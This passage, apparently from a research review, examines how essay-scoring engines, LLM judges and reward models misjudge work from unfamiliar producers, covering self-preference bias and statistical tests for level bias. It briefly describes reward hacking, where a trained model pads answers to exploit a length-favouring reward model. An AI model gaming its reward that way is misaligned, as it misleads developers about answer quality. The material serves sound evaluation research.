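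Zhong and colleagues explain the gaps by the models' nearly faultless language and shallow content. Their feature measurements, which include 200 essays by real test-takers for comparison, support the claim about language. GPT-4o's score for mechanical errors was about half as bad as the test-takers', its score for usage errors was less than half as bad, and its words were longer. Essay length can't explain the gaps, because the sum of the organisation and development features implies that the test-takers wrote more, at about 600 words per essay compared with GPT-4o's 520. The test-takers' discourse units were also longer, at roughly 73 words each compared with 44. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign of strong structure and coherence in human writing, but the number of words per unit can't show that.

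So the most likely cause is concept shift. Among students, few errors and a rich vocabulary usually go with careful thinking, and e-rater's weights reflect that, but a language model produces clean prose regardless of how good its argument is.

One weakness of the study is that it gives no scores for the students' essays, from either e-rater or the same raters. The comparison with human writing therefore relies on earlier ETS work, in which e-rater's average on issue essays differed from the raters' by only 0.01 standard deviations. If this panel was stricter than usual, its strictness caused some of the gap between its scores and e-rater's. But strictness could hardly explain why the gap was 0.30 for Gemini and 2.22 for Llama.

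The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the error may differ for newer ones. E-rater already scored the best of them between 5 and 5.3. If raters would give a current model's essays a 5 or a 6, e-rater's average could look accurate, although its scores would still be based on the absence of errors and not on the argument.

### Would training on machine essays help?

No published study appears to have added rated machine-written essays to an essay engine's training data and measured the effect. PainterBench found that a similar fix worked well for drawings, but the scorer in that study had hundreds of visual features to reweight, while e-rater has a few measures of form. Training on machine essays could reduce the weight e-rater gives to clean mechanics. That would lower GPT-4o's scores, but it would also give students less credit for a skill that raters are supposed to reward under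 their guidelines.

A more flexible formula might avoid that trade-off. Zhong and colleagues trained classifiers to tell each model's essays from the students' using seven of e-rater's features, and the classifiers were right 95% to 99.5% of the time. Machine essays evidently have combinations of features that students' essays seldom have. A scorer that recognised those combinations could learn to give such essays lower scores without changing most students' scores. This would correct the machine essays' scores overall, but the scorer would still struggle to tell a good machine essay from a bad one, because none of the features measures the quality of the argument. It would also mark down any student whose prose resembled a machine's.

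A testing company might prefer to use the classifier to filter out machine-written essays before the engine scores them. This works less well when people revise the text, or when it comes from a model that the classifier wasn't trained on. Zu, Fauss and Li (2025), in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*, point out that text from unfamiliar models is to be expected in practice.

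An engine built on a language model could in principle judge an essay's argument as well as its prose, but it may give higher scores to text that resembles its own output.

### The case for using engines anyway

Defenders of scoring engines point to the weaknesses of human raters. ETS, in an essay comparing human and automated scoring, lists problems such as severity, inconsistency and the halo effect, in which one good quality raises a rater's opinion of everything else. A fixed engine applies the same formula to every essay. Its errors about a group are also easier to measure and correct than the differing errors of hundreds of raters.

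There is good evidence that scoring engines improve accuracy overall. Wendler and Bridgeman's collection describes a study of 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. The study used different ways of scoring one attempt to predict the score human raters gave the other.

| Scoring of each essay | Predictions within half a point |
|---|---|
| One rater | 72.9% |
| One rater, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
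| Two raters | 76.6% |
| Average of one rater and e-rater | 77.7% |

Averaging a human rating with e-rater's score was the most accurate method, but it would have left half of e-rater's error in the test-taker's score. For an average issue essay from mainland China, that half is about 0.22 points.

ETS chose to use e-rater as a check on human scores for the GRE. A human rater scores the essay, and if e-rater's score differs by more than half a point, a second human reads it and ETS averages the two human ratings. E-rater's score never counts towards the result. ETS expected 41% of issue essays to need a second reading, so the method still saves more than half the cost of second readings.

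Sending an essay to a second reader when the human rater and e-rater disagree protects test-takers from e-rater's bias, but it does little to guard against machine-written essays. In Zhong and colleagues' study, about half of GPT-4's essays would have gone to a second reader, only slightly more than the 41% for ordinary essays. If the rater and e-rater both overrate a fluent essay, it doesn't go to a second reader.

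Language models that a company hosts and updates may also score less consistently over time. Gayed cites a 2024 study by Pack, Barrett and Escalante in which GPT-4 agreed best with human raters of the four models tested, but the models' agreement with those raters declined between two points in time. A school that had checked such a scorer for bias would need to check it again after an update. Many teachers skip the check. Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report has seen many of them write in webinars that they already grade with ChatGPT, Claude and similar apps, where there may be no second reader to notice an error.

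## Trained judges and reward models on outputs from unfamiliar models

AI developers use automated judges to compare and train language models. The judges usually learn from answers by existing models and then score answers by later ones. In one large test, judges trained on older models' answers were about four percentage points less accurate at scoring newer models' answers than judges trained on answers from newer models. Accuracy can fall further when a developer trains a model to get high scores from a judge, because that training produces answers unlike any the judge learned from. Judges built on language models also tend to favour machine-written text more than people do, and some favour their own text even more.

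### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model gives an answer a single number, its reward. Developers usually start from a language model and add a layer that outputs this number, as *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) describes. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard formula. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the predicted probability that y₁ beats y₂ is

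$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

and training minimises the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

When both answers get the same reward, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer's reward is two points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

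The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. If both answers in every pair come from the same producer, a reward model could add two points to the score of everything one producer writes without changing the loss. Training on such pairs therefore doesn't prevent a level bias between producers, and testing on them can't reveal one.

A fine-tuned judge does a similar job in words. It is a language model with extra training in comparing two answers, and it typically writes an explanation before naming the better one. For judges without this training, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known prompt with instructions to ignore the answers' length and order.

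### Older judges, newer answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on answers to competition maths problems. Each judge's training answers came from either three older models, including Gemma 2, or three newer ones, including Gemma 3. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

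Each pair contained a right answer and a wrong answer by the same model, so the better answer was known and a judge couldn't identify it by recognising a better model's style. Length could still have been a clue, although judges were prompted to ignore it. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

The table averages the published accuracies over three judges, each trained in three ways, on problems absent from training.

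| Answers used to train the judge | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Older models' | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Newer models' | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Singh and colleagues measure how future-proof a judge is by comparing its accuracy on newer and older answers. All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 3.6 points on average. But the untrained judges also did 3.5 points worse on the newer answers, so the drop is probably mostly because those answers are harder to judge, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing.

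Retraining gives better evidence of a mismatch. When scoring the same newer answers, judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones by 0.3 to 7.6 points, with an average of 4.1. On older answers they did about a point worse than the judges trained on older ones, so newer answers weren't just better training material in general. Retraining helped less on a broader set of multiple-choice questions, with gains of 1.3 to 4.4 points.

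Training a new judge from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Singh and colleagues also tried training an existing judge further on newer answers. They report that for two of the three judges, this worked nearly as well as retraining from scratch. Their table of raw accuracies doesn't support that. On newer answers to unfamiliar problems, further training raised the three judges' accuracy by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while full retraining raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4.

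Unfamiliar problems reduced the judges' accuracy at least as much as unfamiliar models did. The judges were about five points less accurate on new problems than on new answers to problems from their training data. A developer who tests a judge on new answers to the same problems could easily overestimate its accuracy.

The newer models in this test were mostly successors to the older ones, so a judge's performance might drop more on outputs from an unrelated developer's model. The test also doesn't measure whether a judge scores all of one model's answers too high or too low, because both answers in each pair came from the same model.

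### The reward model and the model it trains

Malik and colleagues tested two uses of reward models. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models can find the best of four answers. Across 113 reward models, scores on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with how well they did at best-of-N selection, where they chose among 16 answers that the open model Tulu 3 wrote to each prompt. This is a good case of transfer, since the benchmark's answers came mostly from language models other than Tulu 3, and the reward models had many different origins.

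Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 with 17 reward models. Three of these were poor, either deliberately or by accident, and the table shows the other 14. Before this training, Tulu 3 averaged 54.1 on the final tests.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Tulu 3 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
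| Tulu 3 | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and were best at choosing among Tulu 3's answers, but training with them barely improved Tulu 3. Reward models built from Tulu 3 with the same combined preference data led to scores about five points higher, so the preference data don't explain the small improvement.

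These reward models chose among Tulu 3's ordinary answers better than the others did, so those answers were not too unfamiliar for them either. The trouble seems to have started when training changed the answers. However, all three of these reward models came from one starting model, and a difference in the scale of their rewards could also have disrupted training. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, so a badly chosen penalty is a less likely cause.

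They advise copying the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, since downloading the finished reward model may not work. An earlier benchmark study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results in the language models trained with them.

### Why training creates its own shift

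Reinforcement learning of this kind usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal solution gives an answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_start is the starting model's probability. Any error in the reward is therefore magnified along with real quality. Malik and colleagues mostly used β = 0.05. At that setting, an answer that the reward model overrates by 0.2 would become 55 times as likely relative to an equally good answer that it rates correctly. Training doesn't run all the way to this solution, but it moves in that direction.

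Picking the best of 16 answers also favours answers that the reward model overrates, but it can only choose from what the original model wrote, and it can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely as before. This may be why the Llama-based reward models worked well for choosing answers but badly for training.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls the resulting loss of accuracy a reward-model generalisation gap, the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training answers and on answers from the model it has trained. For example, if people preferred longer answers in the original pairs because those answers were more thorough, the reward model may learn to reward length. The language model can then get a higher reward by padding its answers, which is called reward hacking. Length was a useful clue in the original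 pairs but becomes misleading, much as hatching did in Claude Opus 5's drawings.

Collecting new preferences during training would help the reward model keep up with the changing language model, but it takes time and money. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a method that reuses the old preferences instead. The method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to labelled answers that the current language model has become more likely to write. This clearly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But if the language model discovers a style that none of the labelled answers use, the method can't correct for it, because it only reweights existing answers.

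Two judges trained on the same data can differ greatly in how they handle new wording. In controlled experiments in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), ordinary reward models kept perfect accuracy when the answers were paraphrased. Implicit reward models, which calculate the reward from the probabilities a language model gives to the answer's words, were extremely inaccurate on the same paraphrases. Paraphrasing is a mild change, however, because the content stays the same.

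### When the unfamiliar producer is a person

Most preference data consist of machine-written answers, so human writing can be unfamiliar to a reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) makes this point about a collection of social media posts it uses to test reward models, and reports that the models are biased against African American Language compared with mainstream English. Some of its text pairs came from automatic translation between the two, so translation artefacts may account for part of the difference.

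*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that existing reward models tended to favour machine-written stories over human ones. In its benchmark, judges pick the best of four stories. GPT-4o did best of the existing judges, at 66.3%, and three reward models scored clearly below the 25% expected from guessing. Four language models usually voted on the best story before people checked the result, so the correct answers aren't purely human judgments.

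Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs, nearly half of them built from human stories. It reached 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for the same language model without this training. In their first attempt, they paired human stories directly with machine ones. The reward model learned very quickly but performed poorly, partly because the two kinds of story looked so different on the surface. This would be expected if it had learned to recognise who wrote a story rather than how good it was. In some later pairs, a machine wrote both stories, but only one drew on the human original. Xia and colleagues assumed that this version was better and checked only 20 pairs, so their reward model could have learned to overrate human-like writing.

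### Do language models favour machine-written text?

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. Both options were the same item, one with a human-written description and the other with a machine-written one. Research assistants also made these choices, without being told which descriptions were machine-written. The table shows how often the models and the assistants chose the option with the machine-written description.

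| Items | Text by GPT-4: people | Text by GPT-4: models | Text by GPT-3.5: people | Text by GPT-3.5: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

GPT-4 may write better abstracts than scientists do, so Laurito and colleagues count a judge's preference for AI-written text as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's preference. By that standard, the evidence of bias is strong for products and much weaker for papers and films.

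Part of the gap between people and models on papers may come from how the answers were counted. The study's preprint, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), counted a person's "no preference" against the machine text but left out models' invalid answers. Leaving out "no preference" answers too would raise the rate at which people preferred GPT-3.5's abstracts from 46% to 53%. For products, the rate would rise only from 29% to 34%, still far below the models' rate.

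The researchers asked for machine abstracts of about the same length as the human ones, because they were otherwise two to three times as long. They did not do this for products or films, so the largest bias could partly be a preference for length. They showed each pair in both orders so that a tendency to choose the first item would not favour either kind of text. That tendency still moves the result toward 50%, so the real preference may be stronger than the table shows.

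Only six people judged each kind of item. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) agree in *Reply to Yu et al* that larger and more varied panels are needed. They also suggest a simpler description of the result, in which models respond to a style common in machine text and treat it as evidence about the product.

Whether a judge looks biased can depend on which readers it is compared with. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts by expert writers with excerpts by prompted language models. Readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human excerpts; their odds of choosing the AI's were 0.13 to 1 for writing quality. College-educated general readers leaned toward the AI's, with odds of 1.82 to 1. A judge that chose the AI's excerpt 60% of the time would therefore look heavily biased compared with the trained writers,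 but not compared with the general readers.

Hiding the source may not keep a panel from guessing it, either. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators told machine text from human text 87.6% of the time on average. People did not always prefer the human text, especially when they couldn't clearly tell which it was.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked people and a language model for scores from 1 to 5 instead of choices. The raters scored 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models, without being told who had written them.

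| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge strongly favours AI stories. The creativity scores hardly support this, because the judge put AI stories 0.10 points ahead and people put them 0.11 ahead. But the judge gave nearly every story a 5 for creativity, which left almost no room for a larger gap. The novelty scores are better evidence, since the judge put AI stories 0.70 points ahead and people put them only 0.15 ahead.

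The judge also ranked the human stories poorly. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise (Kendall's tau, which is usually lower than Spearman's). The judge's scores were crowded near the top of the scale, which makes a high correlation difficult, so a judge that used the whole scale might do better.

Two studies look at features that distinguish machine text from human text. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that judges favoured machine-written summaries more often when these shared fewer words and phrases with the human summary. This held even for summaries by small models, so better quality is a less convincing explanation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested markdown, the headings and bullet points common in chatbot answers. On 30 pairs of answers, four of five judges chose the markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than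 people did. With so few pairs, the smallest gap could be due to chance, but the largest, 97% for the judge against 57% for people, is unlikely to be.

### Machine text, or the judge's own?

A judge can favour another model's text as strongly as that model does. In Laurito and colleagues' preprint, GPT-4 chose products with its own descriptions 88% of the time. Mixtral 8x22B chose the products with GPT-4's descriptions 95% of the time, and Llama 3 70B did so 89% of the time. The pattern was similar for abstracts.

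It helps to divide the average score that judge j gives to producer p into parts:

$$s_{jp} = q_p + g_j + m_p + d_{jp}$$

Here q is the quality that people see, g is the judge's generosity toward all text, m is a bonus that all language-model judges give to machine-written text, and d is an extra bonus for the judge's own text. Comparing a judge's choices with people's measures m and d together. Comparing a judge's score for an answer with other language models' scores for it removes q and m, but leaves d mixed with any difference in generosity. Comparing ranks instead of scores removes that difference too, because generosity raises all of a judge's scores equally without changing their order.

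*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges give the same answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, and seven still did so without a grading rubric. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding names is a poor safeguard. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own.

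Reward models show a milder version of this bias. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each type of reward model ranked answers from the language model it was built on, or from a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did, even when the reward models were trained on the same preference data. This is a reason to doubt any comparison in which one competitor is related to the judge, even if the judge never scores its own outputs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this by having every judge score only other models' outputs and then checking whether judges favour models from their own family.

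*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no self-preference after adjusting for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. Ten models scored selections made by themselves and by one another. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest apparent preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge also rated them among the best. A selection may carry less of a model's style than its prose does, so the finding doesn't contradict the medical result.

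A judge can also choose its own wrong answer out of ignorance, since a model that got a question wrong probably can't tell which answer is right when it judges the same question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly capable model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

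Predictability may explain both biases. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites research in which language models gave higher ratings to text they could predict more easily. A model should predict its own text most easily, followed by text from related models, then other machine text, then human writing. That order would fit most of these results. But people in Tutone and colleagues' study also rated more predictable stories slightly higher, so some preference for predictability is legitimate.

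Using a panel of different judges reduces the effect of each judge's bias towards its own text, but not of a bias towards machine text that all the judges share. If five judges each favour their own text by one point and all favour machine text by one point, averaging their scores cuts the advantage for any one judge's text to 0.2 points but leaves the full point for machine text. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), panels, high agreement between judges and swapping the order of answers all fail to remove shared biases. When judges and people rated how verbose some answers were in that study, the judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

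## Test designs that reveal or hide the failure

A developer or user can find these errors before relying on a judge only if the test data include work by the new producers. What the test reveals also depends on who rated the work, how the analysis combines the groups, and how many producers the test covers.

### Five designs

| Design | What is new in the test data | What it can reveal | What it misses |
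|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | The items | Memorised training items | Failure on producers who are rare or absent |
| New raters | The raters | A scorer fitted to one panel's tastes | Failure on new producers |
| New task | The prompt | Shortcuts tied to the old task | Failure on new producers |
| Held-out group | The producers | Wrong order within an unfamiliar group | Level bias, if a different panel rated each group |
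| Crossed panel | Nothing, necessarily | Wrong order and level bias, group by group | Standards that all the raters share |

AuDrA's tests went from the first row to the third, but the last one changed several things at once. *PainterBench* changed one thing at a time, leaving out each model in turn and, separately, each starting shape. With a shape left out, the refitted scorer still reached a correlation of 0.84, so it worked well on new shapes. A stricter test would leave out a model and a shape together, since a real user is likely to encounter both new models and new shapes.

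In a crossed design, the same raters score every group's work on the same task, in shuffled order and without knowing who made what. A harsh rater is then harsh to every group, which keeps the comparison fair. Rondini and colleagues came close to this design by showing each rater 120 pictures, split evenly among the four groups. The even split also keeps z-scoring from erasing real differences between the groups.

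A crossed panel and a held-out group test work best together, with one panel rating the held-out children's drawings alongside adults' test drawings.

Many studies instead check a judge on one group and use it on all of them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to score 480 responses from several models. The human check covered 50 responses, all written by Claude Opus 4.7 under one of the study's conditions. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish the judge's accuracy elsewhere. Even with perfect agreement on those 50, the judge could still have scored the other models more harshly.

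### How pooling hides a failure or creates agreement

Suppose a share p of the items comes from group A and the rest from group B. To keep the formula short, assume that the raters' scores and the scorer's scores both have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the raters put B's average $d_H$ above A's and the scorer puts it $d_M$ above, the pooled correlation is

$$r = \frac{p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B + p(1-p)\,d_H d_M}{\sqrt{\left[1 + p(1-p)\,d_H^2\right]\left[1 + p(1-p)\,d_M^2\right]}}$$

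where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the correlations within the groups.

| Scorer | r in A | r in B | Raters' gap | Scorer's gap | B's share | Pooled r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 50% | 0.81 |
| Reverses the groups | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Ranks poorly within both groups | 0.30 | 0.30 | +2.5 | +2.5 | 50% | 0.73 |
| Can't rank group B | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.72 |

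The last three scorers have nearly the same pooled correlation but completely different faults. The one that ranks poorly gets its correlation of 0.73 almost entirely from the large difference between the groups, which it might detect from something as simple as shaky lines. If a school used it to compare children, the scores would be mostly noise.

All three figures would also seem acceptable in a published study. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.69 between judges and experts across 13 studies. The review recommends interpreting correlation separately from agreement on the scores themselves, and the results in the table are a reason to analyze the producers separately as well.

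*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports separate results for each of the three language models whose analogies its judge scored. The judge's rank correlation with people was 0.66 overall, 0.81 for Qwen, 0.60 for Gemma and 0.50 for Llama. With only 30 items per model, the gap between Qwen and Llama is suggestive at best. The paper also notes that Llama's outputs differed less from one another, which makes them harder to rank.

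Measuring agreement as well as correlation catches some failures that correlation misses. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 language-model judges, and 36 had a high enough correlation with people. Only 27 of those also passed a test that compared their agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. But an agreement figure pooled across groups can still hide errors in scoring a small group's work, as a pooled correlation can.

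### A regression that separates the two errors

With ratings from a crossed panel, one regression can test for both a level bias and a change in what the scores mean:

$$H = b_0 + b_1 M + b_2 G + b_3 (M \times G) + \varepsilon$$

H is the human rating and M is the machine's score minus 3, the middle of a five-point scale. G is 0 for the training population and 1 for the new one. In the example below, the values are invented, adults are the training population, and children are the new one.

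| Coefficient | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | 3.0 | Raters' average for adults' drawings that the machine gives a 3 |
| $b_1$ | 1.0 | Rise in adults' ratings for each extra machine point |
| $b_2$ | −0.8 | Difference between children's and adults' ratings when the machine gives both a 3 |
| $b_3$ | −0.6 | Difference between the children's slope and the adults' |

At a machine score of 3, raters give adults' drawings 3.0 and children's 2.2, so the machine scores the children's drawings 0.8 points too high. The children's slope is 0.4, and the gap grows with the machine score. It is only 0.2 points at a machine score of 2, but 1.4 points at a machine score of 4, where raters give adults' drawings 4.0 and children's 2.6. No single constant could correct the children's scores, and reporting only $b_2$ would misstate the gap at both ends of the scale.

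A slope near zero means that the machine's scores barely predict the order of the children's drawings. A slope of 0.4 could mean that the machine ranks the drawings badly, or that it ranks them well but exaggerates the differences between them, so the correlation within the group is still needed to tell which.

The regression can also flag an unbiased scorer when the groups' averages differ, as with Gayed's essays, because work with the same score may then differ in quality between groups. If two groups have true averages of 3 and 4 and the scorer's reliability is 0.8, a drawing that gets a 3.5 is probably worth 3.4 in the weaker group and 3.6 in the stronger one. Raters will then give the stronger group's drawings 0.2 points more at the same machine score, so the scorer will look too harsh on that group.

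Swapping H and M reverses this problem. Noise in the ratings now distorts the result and makes the same scorer look too generous to the stronger group. Running the regression both ways is therefore useful, because if the scorer looks too generous to the same group in both versions, noise is an unlikely explanation.

*Play Favorites* (2025) also uses human scores as the comparison when it estimates how much language-model judges favour their own model family.

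### How large a gap is too large

Testing companies usually summarise level bias with the standardised mean difference. For group g, it is

$$\text{SMD}_g = \frac{\bar{M}_g - \bar{H}_g}{SD(H)}$$

where SD(H) is the standard deviation of the human ratings for everyone. Some researchers convert both sets of scores to z-scores across the whole sample first. This removes any error that affects everybody equally and leaves only the differences between groups.

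The usual limits come from guidelines for high-stakes tests that Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, published in 2012. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate three of them:

- The machine and human scores should have a quadratic weighted kappa or correlation of at least 0.70.
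- That agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The standardised mean difference should be below 0.15.

The limit for a single group of test-takers is stricter, at 0.10 in either direction. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, take this figure from the same 2012 paper.

ETS's current guide, *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), is less strict about the numbers. It describes 0.10 or 0.15 as common limits for groups, recommends confidence intervals, and treats thresholds as checkpoints, not automatic passes or failures. In one of its cases, two essay questions had gaps above 0.10 for a racial or ethnic group. The testing programme kept the question with the 0.12 gap because the group was small and a review found nothing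 unfair. It stopped using the question with the 0.145 gap, which had potentially troublesome wording, affected a large group and had poor statistics overall. The first group's small size is a good reason to doubt the 0.12 estimate, but a real gap would be no less harmful to the people in that group.

Loukina and colleagues show that the measure can also produce false alarms. They made artificial scores for a test of spoken English by adding random noise to the human ratings, so the scores couldn't depend on anyone's first language. The scores correlated at 0.83 with the ratings, yet German speakers had a gap of −0.13 and Japanese speakers one of +0.11. These gaps arose because imperfect predictions tend toward the middle, and German speakers had the highest average rating and Japanese speakers the lowest. In a sample where every language group had the same mix of ratings, every gap was smaller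 than 0.02.

The measure can miss a real bias for the same reason. Loukina and colleagues also tested a speech-scoring engine trained on equal numbers of speakers of six languages. The engine passed the check for German speakers, with a gap of 0.08. But among people with the same human ratings, it scored German speakers 0.20 points higher than Spanish speakers, and Japanese speakers 0.31 points lower. The pull toward the middle had hidden some of the engine's bias in favor of German speakers.

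Part of that 0.51-point difference probably comes from noise in the ratings, since two raters' scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.66 and the two groups' averages are a point apart. By a rough calculation, even an unbiased engine would show a difference of about 0.3 points. McCaffrey and colleagues favour methods that compare people with equal true scores, meaning the average rating a person would get from all possible trained raters, but they say these methods have no established thresholds yet.

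Developers can also pass a test of each group's average error in a way that makes other comparisons less fair. When Loukina and colleagues trained a separate model for each first language, the average gap between machine and human scores no longer differed significantly by language. But first language now explained 13.5% of the variation in scoring error among people with the same rating, up from 6.2%. The models had in effect learned each group's average and moved individual scores toward it. This may be acceptable if nobody compares the groups, but it is a poor way to score an international exam.

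Another statistic, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), combines errors of order, level and spread:

$$\text{PRMSE} = \rho^2 - \frac{(\mu_M - \mu_T)^2}{\text{Var}(T)} - \frac{\left[\rho\,SD(T) - SD(M)\right]^2}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

T is the true score, ρ is the machine's correlation with it, and the μ terms are averages. If ρ is 0.90 and the scores have the ideal spread, PRMSE is 0.81. An offset of 0.4 standard deviations lowers it to 0.65. McCaffrey and colleagues suggest that a scorer below 0.70 has very limited support, while one above 0.95 can mostly replace a human rater.

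Calculating PRMSE for each group helps, but this requires two or more ratings for at least some items. PRMSE can also conflict with other statistics. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question with a PRMSE of only 0.25, even though its kappa was 0.86 and its mean difference was 0.01.

The simplest check compares a judge's average scores for two groups with human raters' averages for the same work, but language-model judges rarely get one. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge gave work produced with GPT models an average of 3.85 and work produced with Claude models 3.56. Three people gave the same work 3.52 and 3.40. The judge's gap between the model families was 0.29 points, more than twice the people's gap of 0.12. Whether the extra 0.17 points reflects bias or chance depends on the number of items and the spread of their scores.

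### Baselines and changes of style

Studies that compare a scorer with a simple baseline, such as a count of ink or words, should do so separately for each group. Patterson and colleagues chose a pixel count as their baseline because it predicts people's ratings and a network could easily learn to imitate it. In a new group, the count may no longer predict the ratings, and beating it would then be weaker evidence that the scorer works.

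Changing an item's style while keeping its content gives more direct evidence. A researcher could add hatching to a drawing, repeat earlier points in an essay, or add bullet points to a chatbot answer. The scorer and a group of people then rate both versions, and the researcher subtracts the change in people's ratings from the change in the scorer's, because the alteration may make the work better or worse.

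Scoring each item before and after changing one feature takes fewer items than comparing groups, because each item is compared with its own edited version. If the change in score varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 50 pairs would give the average change to within about 0.14 points. However, the test only covers features the researcher thinks to change.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives a constructed example of a judge's bias going unnoticed. A student adds style rules to make an AI system's feedback plainer, then uses an LLM judge to compare the old and new versions on 60 practice interviews. The new version scores 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, which looks like a tie. But the judge gives longer feedback higher scores, and the plainer feedback is shorter, so the tie could hide a real improvement. The student had looked at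 a few of the judge's scores and thought they seemed good.

### How many ratings a new group needs

Several items by one person give less information than the same number by different people. If each producer supplies m items, and the scorer's errors on two items by the same producer have a correlation of c, the required number of items grows by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\,c$$

The table assumes that c is 0.3 and that the scorer had a correlation of 0.80 with raters in the training population. In the first row, the correlation stays at 0.80 in the new group. The other rows give an 80% chance of detecting the fall in correlation, treating the original 0.80 as known exactly.

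| Goal | 1 item each | 3 items each | 10 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure level bias to within 0.10 SD | 138 items | 221 items, 74 people | 512 items, 51 people |
| Detect a fall in correlation from 0.80 to 0.60 | 51 items | 82 items, 27 people | 189 items, 19 people |
| Detect a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 | 150 items | 240 items, 80 people | 555 items, 56 people |

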